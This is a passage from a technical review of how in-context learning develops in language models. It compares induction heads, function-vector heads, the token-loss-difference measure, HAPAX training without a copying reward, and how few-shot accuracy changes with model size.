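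Ren and colleagues also looked for attention heads that could explain the order. Some heads' copying scores began to rise at step 200, before the first improvement in format. Copying is enough for the right format, since the model only has to repeat a "0" or "1" that followed an earlier colon. Other heads' copying scores started to fall at step 1,000, as pattern discovery began. The researchers suggest that copying sometimes interferes, because an earlier label may be wrong for the new pair.

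They propose that a different kind of head, the semantic induction head, helps with pattern discovery. When such a head attends to a word, it promotes a related word from the text. In a text about a nice pen for writing, a head that attends to "pen" might promote "nice" or "writing". In the training run, some heads improved at this from the start, and others began to improve after step 1,000 or 2,000.

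The timing is weak evidence that semantic induction heads cause pattern discovery, because the researchers plotted a sample of heads whose scores rose, many other things change in a model over the same period, and they did not remove the heads to see whether accuracy fell. They also trained only one model from scratch, on one dataset. The order of the levels is plausible for the tasks they used, but the times could easily differ in a second run. They acknowledge that their models had only about a billion parameters and that they studied only English and only relations between two words.

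### Few-shot accuracy before strong function vectors

In the Pythia models, few-shot accuracy started to rise about 32 billion tokens before function-vector heads appeared. This is evidence against the view that induction heads only improve the prediction of later tokens and function-vector heads account for all few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads may contribute to the initial rise and function-vector heads to later improvements.

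Induction heads could plausibly raise accuracy by supplying the format of the answer, or the answer itself on extractive tasks, where it can be copied from the prompt. The Pythia result is an average over tasks, so a few extractive tasks could account for the early rise while accuracy on translation or opposites barely changed. Plotting extractive and abstractive tasks separately would show whether this happened.

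But heads could have carried information about the task early in training despite their low function-vector scores. A head scores well only if later layers can turn its output into the right answer. If a model has not yet learned that Cairo is the capital of Egypt, a head could correctly signal "give the capital" and still score close to zero. Finding out would require removing induction heads from a checkpoint between steps 1,000 and 16,000 and testing few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt report ablations only on fully trained models.

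Few-shot accuracy also rises later in training because the model learns more facts and words, which help it answer more questions correctly even if it gets no better at learning from examples. The score includes this improvement unless the researcher subtracts zero-shot accuracy. The token-loss difference largely cancels it, because general knowledge lowers the loss at token 50 as well as at token 500. If the model's use of context did not change late in training, few-shot accuracy would therefore still rise, while the token-loss difference would stay about the same.

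The tasks that Ren and colleagues used are better evidence of a real improvement. A model has to know already that an apple is a fruit, but it can only learn from the examples that fruit–month is 0 and month–fruit is 1. Accuracy on these tasks kept improving until about 41 billion tokens, well after token-loss difference levelled off in other models. Function-vector heads may account for some late improvement of this kind, but concept induction heads may also contribute. Feucht and colleagues found that these heads learn throughout training to attend to the ends of multi-token words, which could help with translation and similar tasks.

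### What a level token-loss difference can hide

The token-loss difference stays level whenever loss falls equally fast at both positions, so it could miss the new mechanisms that Olsson and colleagues thought might form after the phase change. Function-vector heads could be one of them. Kapl and colleagues found that removing these heads does roughly equal damage over most of the text, so forming them may lower the loss at tokens 50 and 500 by similar amounts and barely change the difference. No one has confirmed this by measuring loss at each position while the heads form.

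Lv and colleagues found that even the ability to copy can improve greatly while the token-loss difference stays level. They trained a 12-layer model on 40 billion tokens. To test copying, they joined 50 different sequences of random tokens, repeated the first 12 tokens of one sequence at the end, and checked whether the model continued with that sequence's next six tokens. Accuracy was still low at 10 billion training tokens and rose sharply at 15 billion, although the token-loss difference had settled at 0.5 nats by 1.85 billion.

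They compare this surge to grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to do well on new examples long after it has fitted its training data. The surge may partly reflect their strict test, which could make a fairly gradual improvement in copying look abrupt. A model that must get all six tokens right will succeed about 12% of the time if it has a 70% chance of getting each one, and about 74% of the time if that chance rises to 95%.

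Copying is also easier in ordinary text, because a model seldom has to find one random string among 50, and a familiar name is easier to predict than six random tokens. A model that copies poorly might already get most of the benefit of copying on ordinary text, in which case better copying would add little to the token-loss difference.

The timing of the surge depended on the training setup. When Lv and colleagues doubled the batch size, the model needed about twice as many tokens to copy equally well, because it needed the same number of updates. With dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, the surge came at 10 billion tokens instead of 15 billion. They lacked the computing power to train models that could do few-shot tasks reliably, so their results show that token-loss difference and copying accuracy did not rise together, but provide no direct evidence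 about few-shot accuracy.

### Few-shot ability that fades

Few-shot accuracy doesn't always keep rising. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each sequence had eight labelled characters followed by one without a label. Three of the eight always came from the same class as the unlabelled one, so the model could find the label in the sequence. Each class also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise it instead.

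To see which method the model used, the researchers tested it on sequences in which they randomly relabelled the two classes as 0 and 1. Memorised labels don't help on these sequences, and guessing gives 50% accuracy. The model's score on this test is a form of few-shot accuracy. Token-loss difference would make little sense for these models, because they learn to predict only the final label.

Accuracy rose at first, then gradually declined as the model switched to memorised labels, while the training loss kept falling. Most of these runs lasted 50 million steps, whereas earlier experiments with the same settings had stopped after 500,000, before accuracy peaked. The decline happened in both shallow and deep models, and also when the researchers replaced the images with token vectors from a language model. Having more classes slowed the decline, as did making some classes moderately more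 common than others. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it, at least for as long as the researchers trained the models.

Singh and colleagues did not test large language models. They suggest that the fade may have gone unnoticed there because language has many words, most of them rare. Pythia showed no sign of the fade on the tasks that Yin and Steinhardt used, where its few-shot accuracy was still rising at 300 billion tokens. But the experiment by Singh and colleagues does show that few-shot ability can fade while the loss keeps falling, if the training data let the model manage without it.

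Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, looked inside a two-layer attention-only model during the same kind of decline. The model still used the context at the end. It copied the label it had memorised for the character from the sequence, whichever character that label was next to. It reached 98.7% accuracy on a test that this method can solve.

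The heads in the second layer, which had been the induction heads, hardly changed. When the researchers took earlier checkpoints and replaced their second layer with the one from the end of training, the models behaved almost as before, except for checkpoints from the very beginning of training. The first-layer heads, however, switched from attending to the previous token, which induction requires, to attending to the current one. The second-layer heads then received different information and attended to different labels.

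The two methods compete, but they also share these second-layer heads. Few-shot ability developed quickly only because training was also forming those heads for the slower method. Few-shot ability persisted when the last character was an exact copy of one in the sequence, rather than another image from the same class.

### From induction heads to function-vector heads

Individual heads in language models also change their behaviour during training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many of the top function-vector heads in the trained Pythia models had started out with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. The heads that ended as top induction heads had low function-vector scores throughout training, so none of them had made the opposite change.

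Timing explains part of this asymmetry, since there were no strong function-vector heads early in training. But function-vector heads could have turned into induction heads during the roughly 89% of training that remained after step 16,000. None did, which is modest evidence that the change tends to go one way.

Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures. The first is that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads. A model would learn induction first because it is simpler, and some heads would then switch to a mechanism that solves tasks better. This is supported by the fact that some function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, and that function-vector heads appear later and in slightly deeper layers. It is also consistent with the finding that removing the remaining induction heads from large models has little effect on few-shot accuracy. However,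 it does not explain the function-vector heads whose induction scores were low throughout training.

The second conjecture is that function-vector heads combine induction with something else. On this view, a head's induction score falls because some of its attention now serves other functions. This would explain why function-vector heads still have fairly high induction scores in fully trained models. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations count against this conjecture, but not decisively, because many of the function-vector heads they removed may still have done some induction.

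The falling scores seem to favour the first conjecture. The induction score is measured on repeated random tokens, where there is no task to represent, so a head that had only gained a second function might be expected to keep performing induction there. Still, a low score doesn't prove that a head has stopped contributing to induction. Xu tested every head at ten points in the training of Pythia 1B and two other models of similar size. Some heads counted as induction heads when the circuit first formed and some at the end of training, but only about a third of all these heads counted at both times. Some of the others came to attend mostly to the first token of the text, and removing them no longer harmed induction. Others came to attend to earlier copies of the current token, and removing them still harmed induction, because finding the earlier copy is part of how induction works.

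A head's induction score in Pythia could also fall without the head learning anything new, because the score depends partly on previous-token heads in earlier layers. Something similar happened in the two-layer model that Singh and colleagues studied in 2025. Its second-layer heads changed what they attended to because their input changed, while the heads themselves stayed nearly the same.

The conjectures may each be true of different heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads *during* training and checking whether function-vector heads still develop. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* switched heads off throughout training in a two-layer model, but doing so in a language model would take far more compute. If function-vector heads formed at the usual time without induction heads, the first conjecture would be much less plausible. If they formed late or not at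 all, induction would look like a necessary step towards them, but the result would not show whether function-vector heads still use induction once they have formed.

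## Can few-shot ability develop when copying is not rewarded in training?

A language model can learn abstractive few-shot tasks while developing far fewer strong induction heads than usual. In *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (now titled *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*), Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained models without rewarding them for predicting tokens they could have copied from earlier in the text. They call the method HAPAX, after *hapax legomena*, words that occur only once in a text. Their models were much worse than ordinary models at copying but about as good at tasks such as naming capitals.

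### Why change the training?

Few-shot accuracy starts to rise around the time induction heads form, but many other things in a model improve then too, so the timing alone doesn't show that the heads cause the rise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that ablating an induction head in a final model shows only that the model needs the head by then, not that the ability developed because the induction circuit formed.

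Ablating induction heads in a finished model could mislead in either direction about whether the model needed them to develop few-shot ability. A model might need induction heads early on to build function-vector heads and then stop needing them, so removing them after training would do little harm. Alternatively, a finished model might depend on induction heads only because they formed first, even though it could have learned another method without them.

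To answer this question, researchers have to prevent or weaken induction heads during training and test whether few-shot ability still appears. Olsson and colleagues also changed training by using smeared keys, but this made induction easier, and they measured the difference in loss between earlier and later tokens rather than few-shot accuracy.

Şahin and colleagues first tried to suppress induction heads directly. They added a penalty for high prefix-matching scores on random sequences, but the model still copied in natural text. When they applied the penalty to the training text instead, the scores fell, but the model could still repeat random sequences because its heads had learned to attend one position away from the usual target. They also tried resetting the weights of any head whose score passed 0.3, but a model with 160 million parameters ended up with about three times as many induction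 heads as usual.

These failures show that a model can have a low prefix-matching score and still copy. They also suggest that a model will learn some way to copy as long as copying lowers its loss, so the researchers changed which tokens count towards the loss.

### The masking rule

HAPAX masks some tokens, which means that it leaves them out of the average loss that training reduces. It masks a token if that token and the one before it repeat a pair from earlier in the same context of 2,048 tokens. If xⱼ is the token at position j, the set of masked positions is:

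M = { j : (xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) = (xⱼ₋₁, xⱼ) for some i < j }

In the sentence "the cat saw the dog and the cat ran", with each word as one token, HAPAX masks only the second "cat", because "the cat" has already occurred. The "the" before it still counts toward the loss, since "and the" is a new pair. The model still receives the masked "cat" as input and can use it to predict "ran". If the sentence had ended with "the cat saw", HAPAX would have masked both "cat" and "saw".

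The rule removes the reward for copying and can also penalize it. After the second "the", an induction head would promote "cat", but the next word is "dog", which counts towards the loss. At every unmasked position where the preceding token has occurred before, whatever followed that token earlier must be wrong, because HAPAX would have masked the position if it were right. Literal induction therefore never helps a HAPAX model during training, and it often raises the loss. This gives the model a reason to learn *not* to repeat, which affects its performance on some few-shot tests.

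Şahin and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters from scratch on the Pile, using Pythia's settings. The main runs lasted 19,900 steps, or 41.7 billion tokens. In the HAPAX run, the rule masked 13.2 billion of those tokens, or 31.7%.

The rule misses some near-copies. For example, "National" with a space in front is a different token from "National" without one, although the model represents them with similar vectors. The researchers therefore trained a stricter variant, Thresholded-HAPAX, which treats two tokens as the same if the cosine similarity of their input vectors is above 0.3. This variant masked 52.5% of tokens.

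Masking a third of the tokens could harm a model just because it has less to learn from. As a control, the researchers trained a model with the same number of masked positions per context, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, its loss on held-out text was 2.70 nats, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model and 3.76 for HAPAX. The higher loss under HAPAX is therefore mostly due to *which* tokens it masks. Limited computing power ended the control run at that point, so it doesn't show how random masking would affect few-shot accuracy later in training.

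### How much copying was left

To test copying, the researchers gave each model 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 again, and checked whether it predicted the 25th. The HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's, and the stricter variant's was 89% lower. HAPAX models also became less likely to repeat passages of ordinary text as training went on.

In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 attention heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80% at some point in training, and their scores rose suddenly. In the HAPAX model, only one head did, and scores rose gradually over 1,800 steps. Many of the HAPAX heads that still matched prefixes did not copy. Six of the ten with the highest prefix-matching scores made the right token less likely, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary model.

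Some prefix matching may survive because previous-token heads are useful for other things, such as joining the pieces of a word. To test this, Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer with a strong previous-token head from the ordinary model at step 5,000 and inserted it into an untrained copy of the model with random weights. The highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Two of the three heads with the highest final scores under HAPAX also responded this way. A slight tendency to match prefixes may therefore come from a model's random starting weights, with no reward for copying.

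Few-shot accuracy on extractive tasks fell sharply. The ordinary model scored 94.9% at picking the first of three words, while the HAPAX model scored 19.1%. At finding a person's name in a sentence, they scored 72.0% and 19.9%. There were 28 extractive tasks, and HAPAX did worse on all but one of those where the difference was statistically significant.

### Accuracy on abstractive tasks

The abstractive tests consisted of eight translation tasks and 26 tasks from the collection by Todd and colleagues, with five examples in each prompt. Average accuracy was 20.6% for the ordinary model and 19.5% for HAPAX. The difference was statistically significant on 22 tasks, and HAPAX did better on 13 of those 22.

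Şahin and colleagues also ran the tests with the right answer left out of the examples. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Kind of task | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter rules, such as capitalising the first letter (8 tasks) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings, such as past tenses and opposites (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
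| Facts, such as capitals (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Sentence-level tasks (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All tasks (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

The ordinary model's small lead in the standard test comes from the three sentence-level tasks: sorting news by topic, judging sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions. On the other 31 tasks, HAPAX averages about 20.4%, compared with 18.8% for the ordinary model.

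Some of the tasks that count as abstractive have so few possible answers that the right one often appears in the examples. In one, the model has to name the instrument a musician plays, and there are only four possible answers. If all four were equally common, the right one would appear in at least one of five examples 76% of the time:

1 − (3/4)⁵ ≈ 0.76

A model that repeats an answer from the prompt will sometimes be right even if it has learned nothing about the musician. The answer-excluded test prevents this by using only examples whose answers differ from the correct one. If the musician in the query plays the guitar, none of the examples has "guitar" as its answer.

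The ordinary model got its correct answers on these tasks largely by repeating labels from the examples. When the answer was absent from the examples, its accuracy fell from 23.9% to 0.0% on the instrument task, and its average on the sentence-level tasks fell from 39.2% to 4.7%. Even 39.2% was not much better than guessing, since random guesses would average about 32% with four news topics, two sentiment labels and five options per question.

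Across all 34 tasks, excluding the answer lowered the ordinary model's average to 15.1% and raised HAPAX's to 22.1%. HAPAX did better on 26 of the 28 tasks where the difference was significant.

But the answer-excluded test is also biased. Every answer in its examples is wrong for the query, which favours a model that has learned not to repeat. In the sentiment task, all five examples have the same label, and the right answer is always the other one. HAPAX scored 17.4% on this task in the standard test and 36.8% with the answer excluded. A larger HAPAX model, with 2.8 billion parameters, went from 28.8% to 86.7%. If these models were learning the task from the examples, they should have done worse when every example had the same label. They probably did better because they avoided the label they had just seen.

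The standard test therefore favours the ordinary model on tasks with few answers, and the answer-excluded test favours HAPAX. The fairest comparison is on tasks where almost every query has its own answer, because the exclusion changes little there. HAPAX beat the ordinary model by 78.2% to 55.3% on past tenses and by 76.6% to 63.9% on plurals. On capitals it scored 42.3%, while the ordinary model scored about 30% in both tests. The ordinary model may have lost some of these points by copying words from the prompt, so HAPAX didn't necessarily learn the tasks better, but it learned them at least as well with much less induction.

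The timing is also evidence against induction heads being a necessary first step. Şahin and colleagues repeated the experiment twice with different random starting weights. In both repeats, answer-excluded accuracy stayed below 3% in the ordinary and HAPAX models until about step 3,000, or 6.3 billion tokens, and then rose in both types of model. By then, only the ordinary models had been through the phase change. If few-shot ability on abstractive tasks required the phase change, the HAPAX models should have acquired it later than the ordinary models or not at all.

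Function-vector heads and the concept induction heads that Feucht and colleagues described still developed under HAPAX training, and the model still depended on its function-vector heads for abstractive tasks. But the HAPAX model and the ordinary model may solve these tasks slightly differently. Removing the top two previous-token heads brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero but hurt the HAPAX model less. This doesn't show that the ordinary model needed induction, because previous-token heads do more than provide input to induction heads.

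The stricter variant did much worse, averaging 10.9% in the standard test and 12.8% with the answer excluded. But the stricter mask also removes many tokens that induction could not have predicted, so the variant had much less to learn from. This makes it unclear whether the copying left in the main HAPAX model was supporting its few-shot ability.

The drop was also uneven. The stricter variant scored 29.1% on capitals, almost the same as the ordinary model's 29.6%, and averaged 7.9% on translation, better than either of the other models. Şahin and colleagues suggest that translation did well because words in different languages usually have dissimilar vectors, so the mask left more relevant tokens in place. The stricter variant had almost no ability to copy, so its score on capitals indicates that not all abstractive tasks need strong induction.

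### Token-loss difference without the copyable tokens

Training without a reward for copying had the opposite effect on token-loss difference. In the two repeat runs, the ordinary models' difference peaked at 0.45 nats at step 1,600 and then stayed at about 0.42. The HAPAX models' difference remained near zero until about step 1,800 and then fell steadily below zero, so these models predicted the 500th token worse than the 50th.

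We would expect a negative token-loss difference from a model that is bad at predicting repeated tokens. In the earlier invented example, 15% of tokens are copyable at position 50 and 35% at position 500. Suppose a HAPAX model has a loss of 5.0 nats on copyable tokens and 3.5 on the rest. Its token-loss difference is then 0.20 × (3.5 − 5.0) = −0.3 nats. The difference would be negative even if the model used context well on every token that it couldn't copy.

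Şahin and colleagues therefore propose computing the measure only on texts where neither the 50th nor the 500th token is induction-predictable:

restricted token-loss difference = average of (loss at 50 − loss at 500), over texts where neither position is in M

This rule excludes a text whose 500th token is the second half of a repeated "Mr Dursley", but keeps one in which both tokens complete new pairs. The researchers also computed a stricter version that excludes texts where either token could be predicted from a similar pair.

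On the restricted measure, the ordinary model and HAPAX did not differ significantly. Both improved gradually, with no sudden jump even in the ordinary model. This is the best evidence so far that the jump on natural text comes mostly from copyable tokens, and it is more direct than the earlier evidence from timing.

The restricted measure may hide a small jump. It keeps only tokens for which literal induction gives the wrong answer, and an induction head finds more false matches late in a text than early. When induction heads form in an ordinary model, errors from these matches could cancel out some other improvement that happens at the same time. But HAPAX models, which have far fewer strong induction heads to cause such errors, also improved gradually.

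The size of the restricted difference is harder to interpret than the comparison between models. Many common pairs have already occurred by the 500th token, so the pairs that are new there are probably rarer than those at the 50th. Rarer pairs are harder to predict, which could make a model's use of context look weaker than it is. HAPAX had lower loss than the ordinary model at both positions, but it was trained specifically on tokens that complete new pairs and could learn to rule out repeats.

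The restricted measure helps reconcile HAPAX with a study that appears to contradict it. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated which training texts contribute most to induction heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Many of these texts were highly repetitive, such as computer markup or strings of repeated characters. When the researchers removed the most influential texts, up to 10% of the training texts, induction heads formed later or remained weaker for a time. Duplicating such texts made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random texts had little effect.

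Chen and colleagues found that in-context learning rose and fell with the induction heads, which they describe as "direct causal evidence" of a link. But they measured in-context learning as the loss at the 500th token minus the average loss over the first 50, a form of the later-token measure, which HAPAX also made worse. They did not test few-shot tasks, so their result does not conflict with the finding that few-shot ability on abstractive tasks survives. They acknowledge that other factors could explain part of the link, because repetitive texts might teach a model to use repetition in several ways, only some of which involve induction heads.

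Their experiments also show why it is hard to prevent induction by removing texts. Induction scores still rose when they ignored a random 95% of the training texts while the heads were forming. Almost any text contains repeated pairs, so HAPAX has to mask tokens throughout the training data. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) also targeted individual tokens, giving less weight to those most closely tied to the induction circuit in a model with 3 million parameters. This delayed the circuit or prevented it from forming. They aimed to control the circuit and did not examine what happens to few-shot ability without it.

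### Are induction heads a necessary step?

HAPAX is evidence against the view that a model must go through a sudden phase change, with many strong induction heads, before it can learn abstractive tasks from examples. But HAPAX reduced induction without eliminating it. The main model could still repeat some random sequences, and one of its heads still reached a high prefix-matching score. A small amount of induction might be enough to help few-shot ability develop. If so, one might expect the ability to appear later or be weaker when induction is greatly reduced, but on most abstractive tasks it appeared no later and was no weaker.

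Accuracy was low in both models. On opposites, the ordinary model scored 0.7% and HAPAX 2.2%. Six of the eight translation tasks were below 10% under HAPAX. When neither model can do a task, comparing them gives almost no evidence about whether the task needs induction. The evidence therefore comes mainly from tasks with higher scores, such as past tenses, plurals and capitals. The examples did help, since accuracy on most tasks was higher with five examples than with one.

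HAPAX is also a worse language model by the usual standard. At step 5,000, its loss was 1.09 nats higher than the ordinary model's, so on average it gave the right token about a third as much probability. But HAPAX produced somewhat fluent text more often. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers used as a judge, rated 84% of the ordinary model's continuations of short passages as not fluent, largely because the model kept repeating itself. This repetition makes it a fairly weak baseline for few-shot tasks, and a better-trained ordinary model might outperform HAPAX.

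The main results come from a single pair of 1-billion-parameter models. The two repeat runs showed the same pattern, although they used different hardware and a different number format. The ordinary models had eight and nine heads above 80%, and the HAPAX models had one and two. The researchers trained only one pair of larger models, with 2.8 billion parameters each, on 52.4 billion tokens. In that pair, the HAPAX model averaged 25.2% in the standard test and the ordinary model averaged 23.0%. When the answer was excluded, the averages were 30.3% and 18.4%. The HAPAX model's token-loss difference again got worse.

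The 1-billion-parameter HAPAX training run was also short, ending soon after the point at which function-vector heads appeared in the Pythia models. A model with little induction might fall behind later in training, when an ordinary model makes much of its progress on few-shot tasks.

Even a much longer experiment could show only that few-shot ability can develop without help from induction heads, not that it does so in ordinary models. Yin and Steinhardt's conjecture that some function-vector heads begin as induction heads may still be right about ordinary training, since a model that already has induction heads might well reuse them. Şahin and colleagues conclude only that the developmental link is "weaker than previously hypothesized". Their results support this well for abstractive tasks, but on extractive tasks, training without a reward for copying greatly reduced the models' few-shot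 accuracy.

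## Do the two measures grow together with model size?

Few-shot accuracy rises substantially as language models get larger, while the token-loss difference hardly changes. Olsson and colleagues call this constancy "one of the stranger observations" in their study. After the phase change, the token-loss difference was close to 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters.

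Their full-scale series has six models, with 13 million, 42 million, 200 million, 810 million, 2.7 billion and 13 billion parameters. All six can read 8,192 tokens. To check that the result did not depend on the choice of tokens 50 and 500, the team also measured how far loss fell from various earlier positions to the 8,192nd token. The models still differed only slightly, and from some starting positions loss fell more for the small models.

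### The same fall from a lower start

In an invented example, a small model's average loss falls from 3.6 nats at token 50 to 3.2 at token 500, while a large model's falls from 2.6 to 2.2. Both have a token-loss difference of 0.4 nats, but the large model predicts much better. Its loss is 1 nat lower at both positions, which means it gives the right token about 2.7 times the probability that the small model does.

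Whether the two models gain equally from the text depends on how a researcher summarises the four losses:

| Summary | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Token-loss difference | 0.4 nats | 0.4 nats |
| Average fall for each doubling of position | 0.12 nats | 0.12 nats |
| Fall as a percentage of the loss at token 50 | 11.1% | 15.4% |
| Exponent p, if loss is proportional to 1/(position)ᵖ | 0.051 | 0.073 |

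The last two rows favour the large model. The exponent comes from the power law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to loss by position:

p = log₁₀(L₅₀ ÷ L₅₀₀)

Olsson and colleagues make a good argument that a 0.4-nat improvement after token 50 should count for more in a larger model, or in one trained for longer. Early in training, a model can lower its loss a lot just by memorising which words tend to follow which. Later improvements are smaller and need more sophisticated methods. Similarly, if a large model has already made the easy predictions by token 50, a further 0.4 nats is probably harder to gain.

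However, the percentage is not clearly a better measure, because even a perfect predictor would have some loss. Suppose 1.6 nats of the loss at both positions is unavoidable. The avoidable loss then falls from 2.0 to 1.6 in the small model, or 20%, and from 1.0 to 0.6 in the large one, or 40%. The gap between the models' percentages is now much bigger, although their losses haven't changed. Since nobody knows exactly how much of the loss is unavoidable, the percentage depends on an assumption that the simple difference doesn't need.

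Olsson and colleagues also plotted the slope of loss against the logarithm of position. Between tokens 50 and 500, the average slope equals the token-loss difference divided by a constant, so it cannot distinguish the two invented models. But the slope at each position shows where the gains occur. Around token 100, the small models' loss fell slightly faster than the large models'. The team interpreted this to mean that the small models were making easy gains that the large models had already made.

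### The first ten tokens

Large models get most of their advantage over small ones in the first ten tokens of a text. After that, loss falls by a roughly similar amount in models of every size. A token-loss difference that starts at token 50 therefore leaves out most of large models' advantage.

Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models had lower loss on every token except the first, which has no earlier text to draw on. So one could say that larger models use context better, but mainly when the context is very short. In the invented example, suppose both models have a loss of 8.0 nats on the first token. By token 500, loss has fallen by 4.8 nats in the small model and 5.8 in the large one, so the gain from context grows with size when measured from the first token.

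But most people would not call this gain in-context learning. After "The capital of France is", a large model may give "Paris" a higher probability than a small model does because it learned the fact better in training. It uses the five preceding words to identify the relevant fact, and its loss is lower, but it learns nothing new from those words. Olsson and colleagues suggest that greater knowledge of the world partly explains the large models' early lead. Starting the measurement at token 50 removes much of this effect, but it also removes any real improvement in how quickly a model works out what kind of text it is reading.

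Loss on early tokens also depends on the context length used in training. Kaplan and colleagues trained some models on contexts of only eight tokens, and even fairly small ones could predict very early tokens better than their largest models trained on 1,024-token contexts. The first eight tokens make up less than 1% of the positions predicted in a 1,024-token context, so specialising in them would do little to reduce a model's training loss.

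### Later measurements of loss by position

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, compared four larger models, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. They continued training Meta's Llama 2 models on long texts and fitted this formula to the loss for a context of c tokens:

L(c) = (α/c)^β + γ

Here γ is the loss that remains however long the context gets, and α and β determine how the rest declines. Each model has its own values for all three. In the 70-billion-parameter model, each doubling of the context cut the loss above γ by about 30%. The exponent β was larger in larger models, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that larger models use context more effectively.

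β measures the proportional fall in loss above γ as the context grows, so a larger β can be consistent with the constant token-loss difference. Suppose doubling the context cuts a small model's loss above γ by 20%, from 0.50 nats to 0.40, and a large model's by 30%, from 0.30 to 0.21. The large model has the higher β, but its loss falls by 0.09 nats, slightly less than the small model's 0.10. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of size from that of training, because Xiong and colleagues trained the two smaller models on sequences of 32,768 tokens and the two larger ones on sequences of 16,384.

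*Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) measured the loss of four models, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, on web text. Because the models' tokenizers split text differently, the paper reports loss per character and counts position in characters. The models' losses differed considerably over the first 100 characters, or roughly the first 20 to 25 tokens. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the four had almost the same loss, and it was still falling slowly at around 10,000.

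Here too, much of the difference in loss between models arises before token 50. But in the series that Olsson and colleagues studied, the large models still had lower loss at the end of the text, whereas here the 8-billion-parameter model had about the same late loss as much smaller ones. Parameter count is a poor guide to how good these four models are, because they come from different developers and had different training data. The developers of one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, also used outputs from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to train it.

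In the newest comparison, Kapl and colleagues found that their looped model, which applies a block of layers twice and so has fewer separate parameters, had higher loss than the standard 3-billion-parameter model throughout the text. But it had the larger token-loss difference, because its loss fell further between the early and late positions. At the end of training, the two models had similar scores on 19 few-shot tasks.

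Kapl and colleagues also followed both measures during training. In their three largest models, few-shot scores rose while the token-loss difference fell, because predictions improved more around token 50 than around token 500. So the difference does not always stay level after the phase change. Scheibner and colleagues saw roughly the opposite in a 1.7-billion-parameter model they trained, where loss soon levelled off in short contexts but kept falling in long ones. The two teams used different training data and did not compare exactly the same positions, which may explain the disagreement.

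These studies don't cleanly test whether the token-loss difference is constant across sizes. That would require models of several sizes trained on the same texts, with the same tokenizer and context length. Kapl and colleagues used standard models of three sizes, but the largest differs from the other two in all of these respects. Olsson and colleagues' series is much closer to a fair comparison, but its largest model has 13 billion parameters, which is small for a language model in 2026.

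### Few-shot accuracy in larger models

Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of GPT-3, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and averaged their results over 42 benchmarks scored by accuracy. Zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with size, and few-shot accuracy rose faster. Examples in the prompt therefore raised accuracy more in larger models, which Brown and colleagues took as evidence that larger models are better at in-context learning.

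The average combines tasks with very different results. On CoQA, the model answers a series of questions about a passage and is scored on how much its answers overlap with the right ones. The largest GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples, 84.0 with one and 85.0 in the few-shot setting. On some other tasks, few-shot performance remained poor even at 175 billion parameters.

Few-shot scores also rose with size in the models that Xiong and colleagues trained. Their average on two sets of mathematics problems, with eight examples in the prompt for one set and four for the other, was:

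| Parameters | Average few-shot accuracy in mathematics |
|---|---|
| 7 billion | 10.5% |
| 13 billion | 21.5% |
| 34 billion | 29.0% |
| 70 billion | 41.3% |

Some of this rise probably reflects better mathematics rather than more learning from the prompt, and subtracting zero-shot accuracy would not fully separate the two. Suppose a small model has memorised the capitals of 20% of countries and a large one 80%. Without examples, neither identifies the task as naming a capital, so both score zero. With examples, both identify the task perfectly, and accuracy rises by 20 points for the small model and 80 for the large one, even though both learned the same thing from the prompt.

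### Labels that contradict training

A test measures learning from examples better when knowledge from training cannot help. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) used two such tests. One swapped the labels in the examples, so that positive film reviews were labelled "negative" and vice versa. The other replaced the labels with unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar". Each prompt had 16 examples per class by default.

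In the swapped test, they still scored answers by the original labels, so a model will score below 50% if it follows the examples and above 50% if it ignores them and relies on what "positive" normally means. A model that normally gets 80% right will score 20% if it reverses every answer.

The researchers averaged accuracy over six two-class tasks. With all the example labels swapped, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the examples. Google's PaLM models scored as low as 31%. Small models usually stayed at or above 50%, and none of the GPT-3 models went clearly below that, including the one with 175 billion parameters.

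Lu and colleagues conclude that the ability to override prior knowledge emerges as models get larger. But they count the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 as a "small" model because it behaves like one, which makes the claim partly circular. They also did not know the size of text-davinci-002. The PaLM results are better evidence because the three models (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters) were trained on the same data and differ only in size.

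The results also depend on training. Flan-PaLM is PaLM with instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks written as instructions. It was better than PaLM at learning unrelated labels, and the 8-billion-parameter version gained 9.6 points. But it was worse at following swapped labels, and even the largest version did not get below chance. Instruction tuning apparently made the models better at using examples but also more reliant on the normal meaning of the labels.

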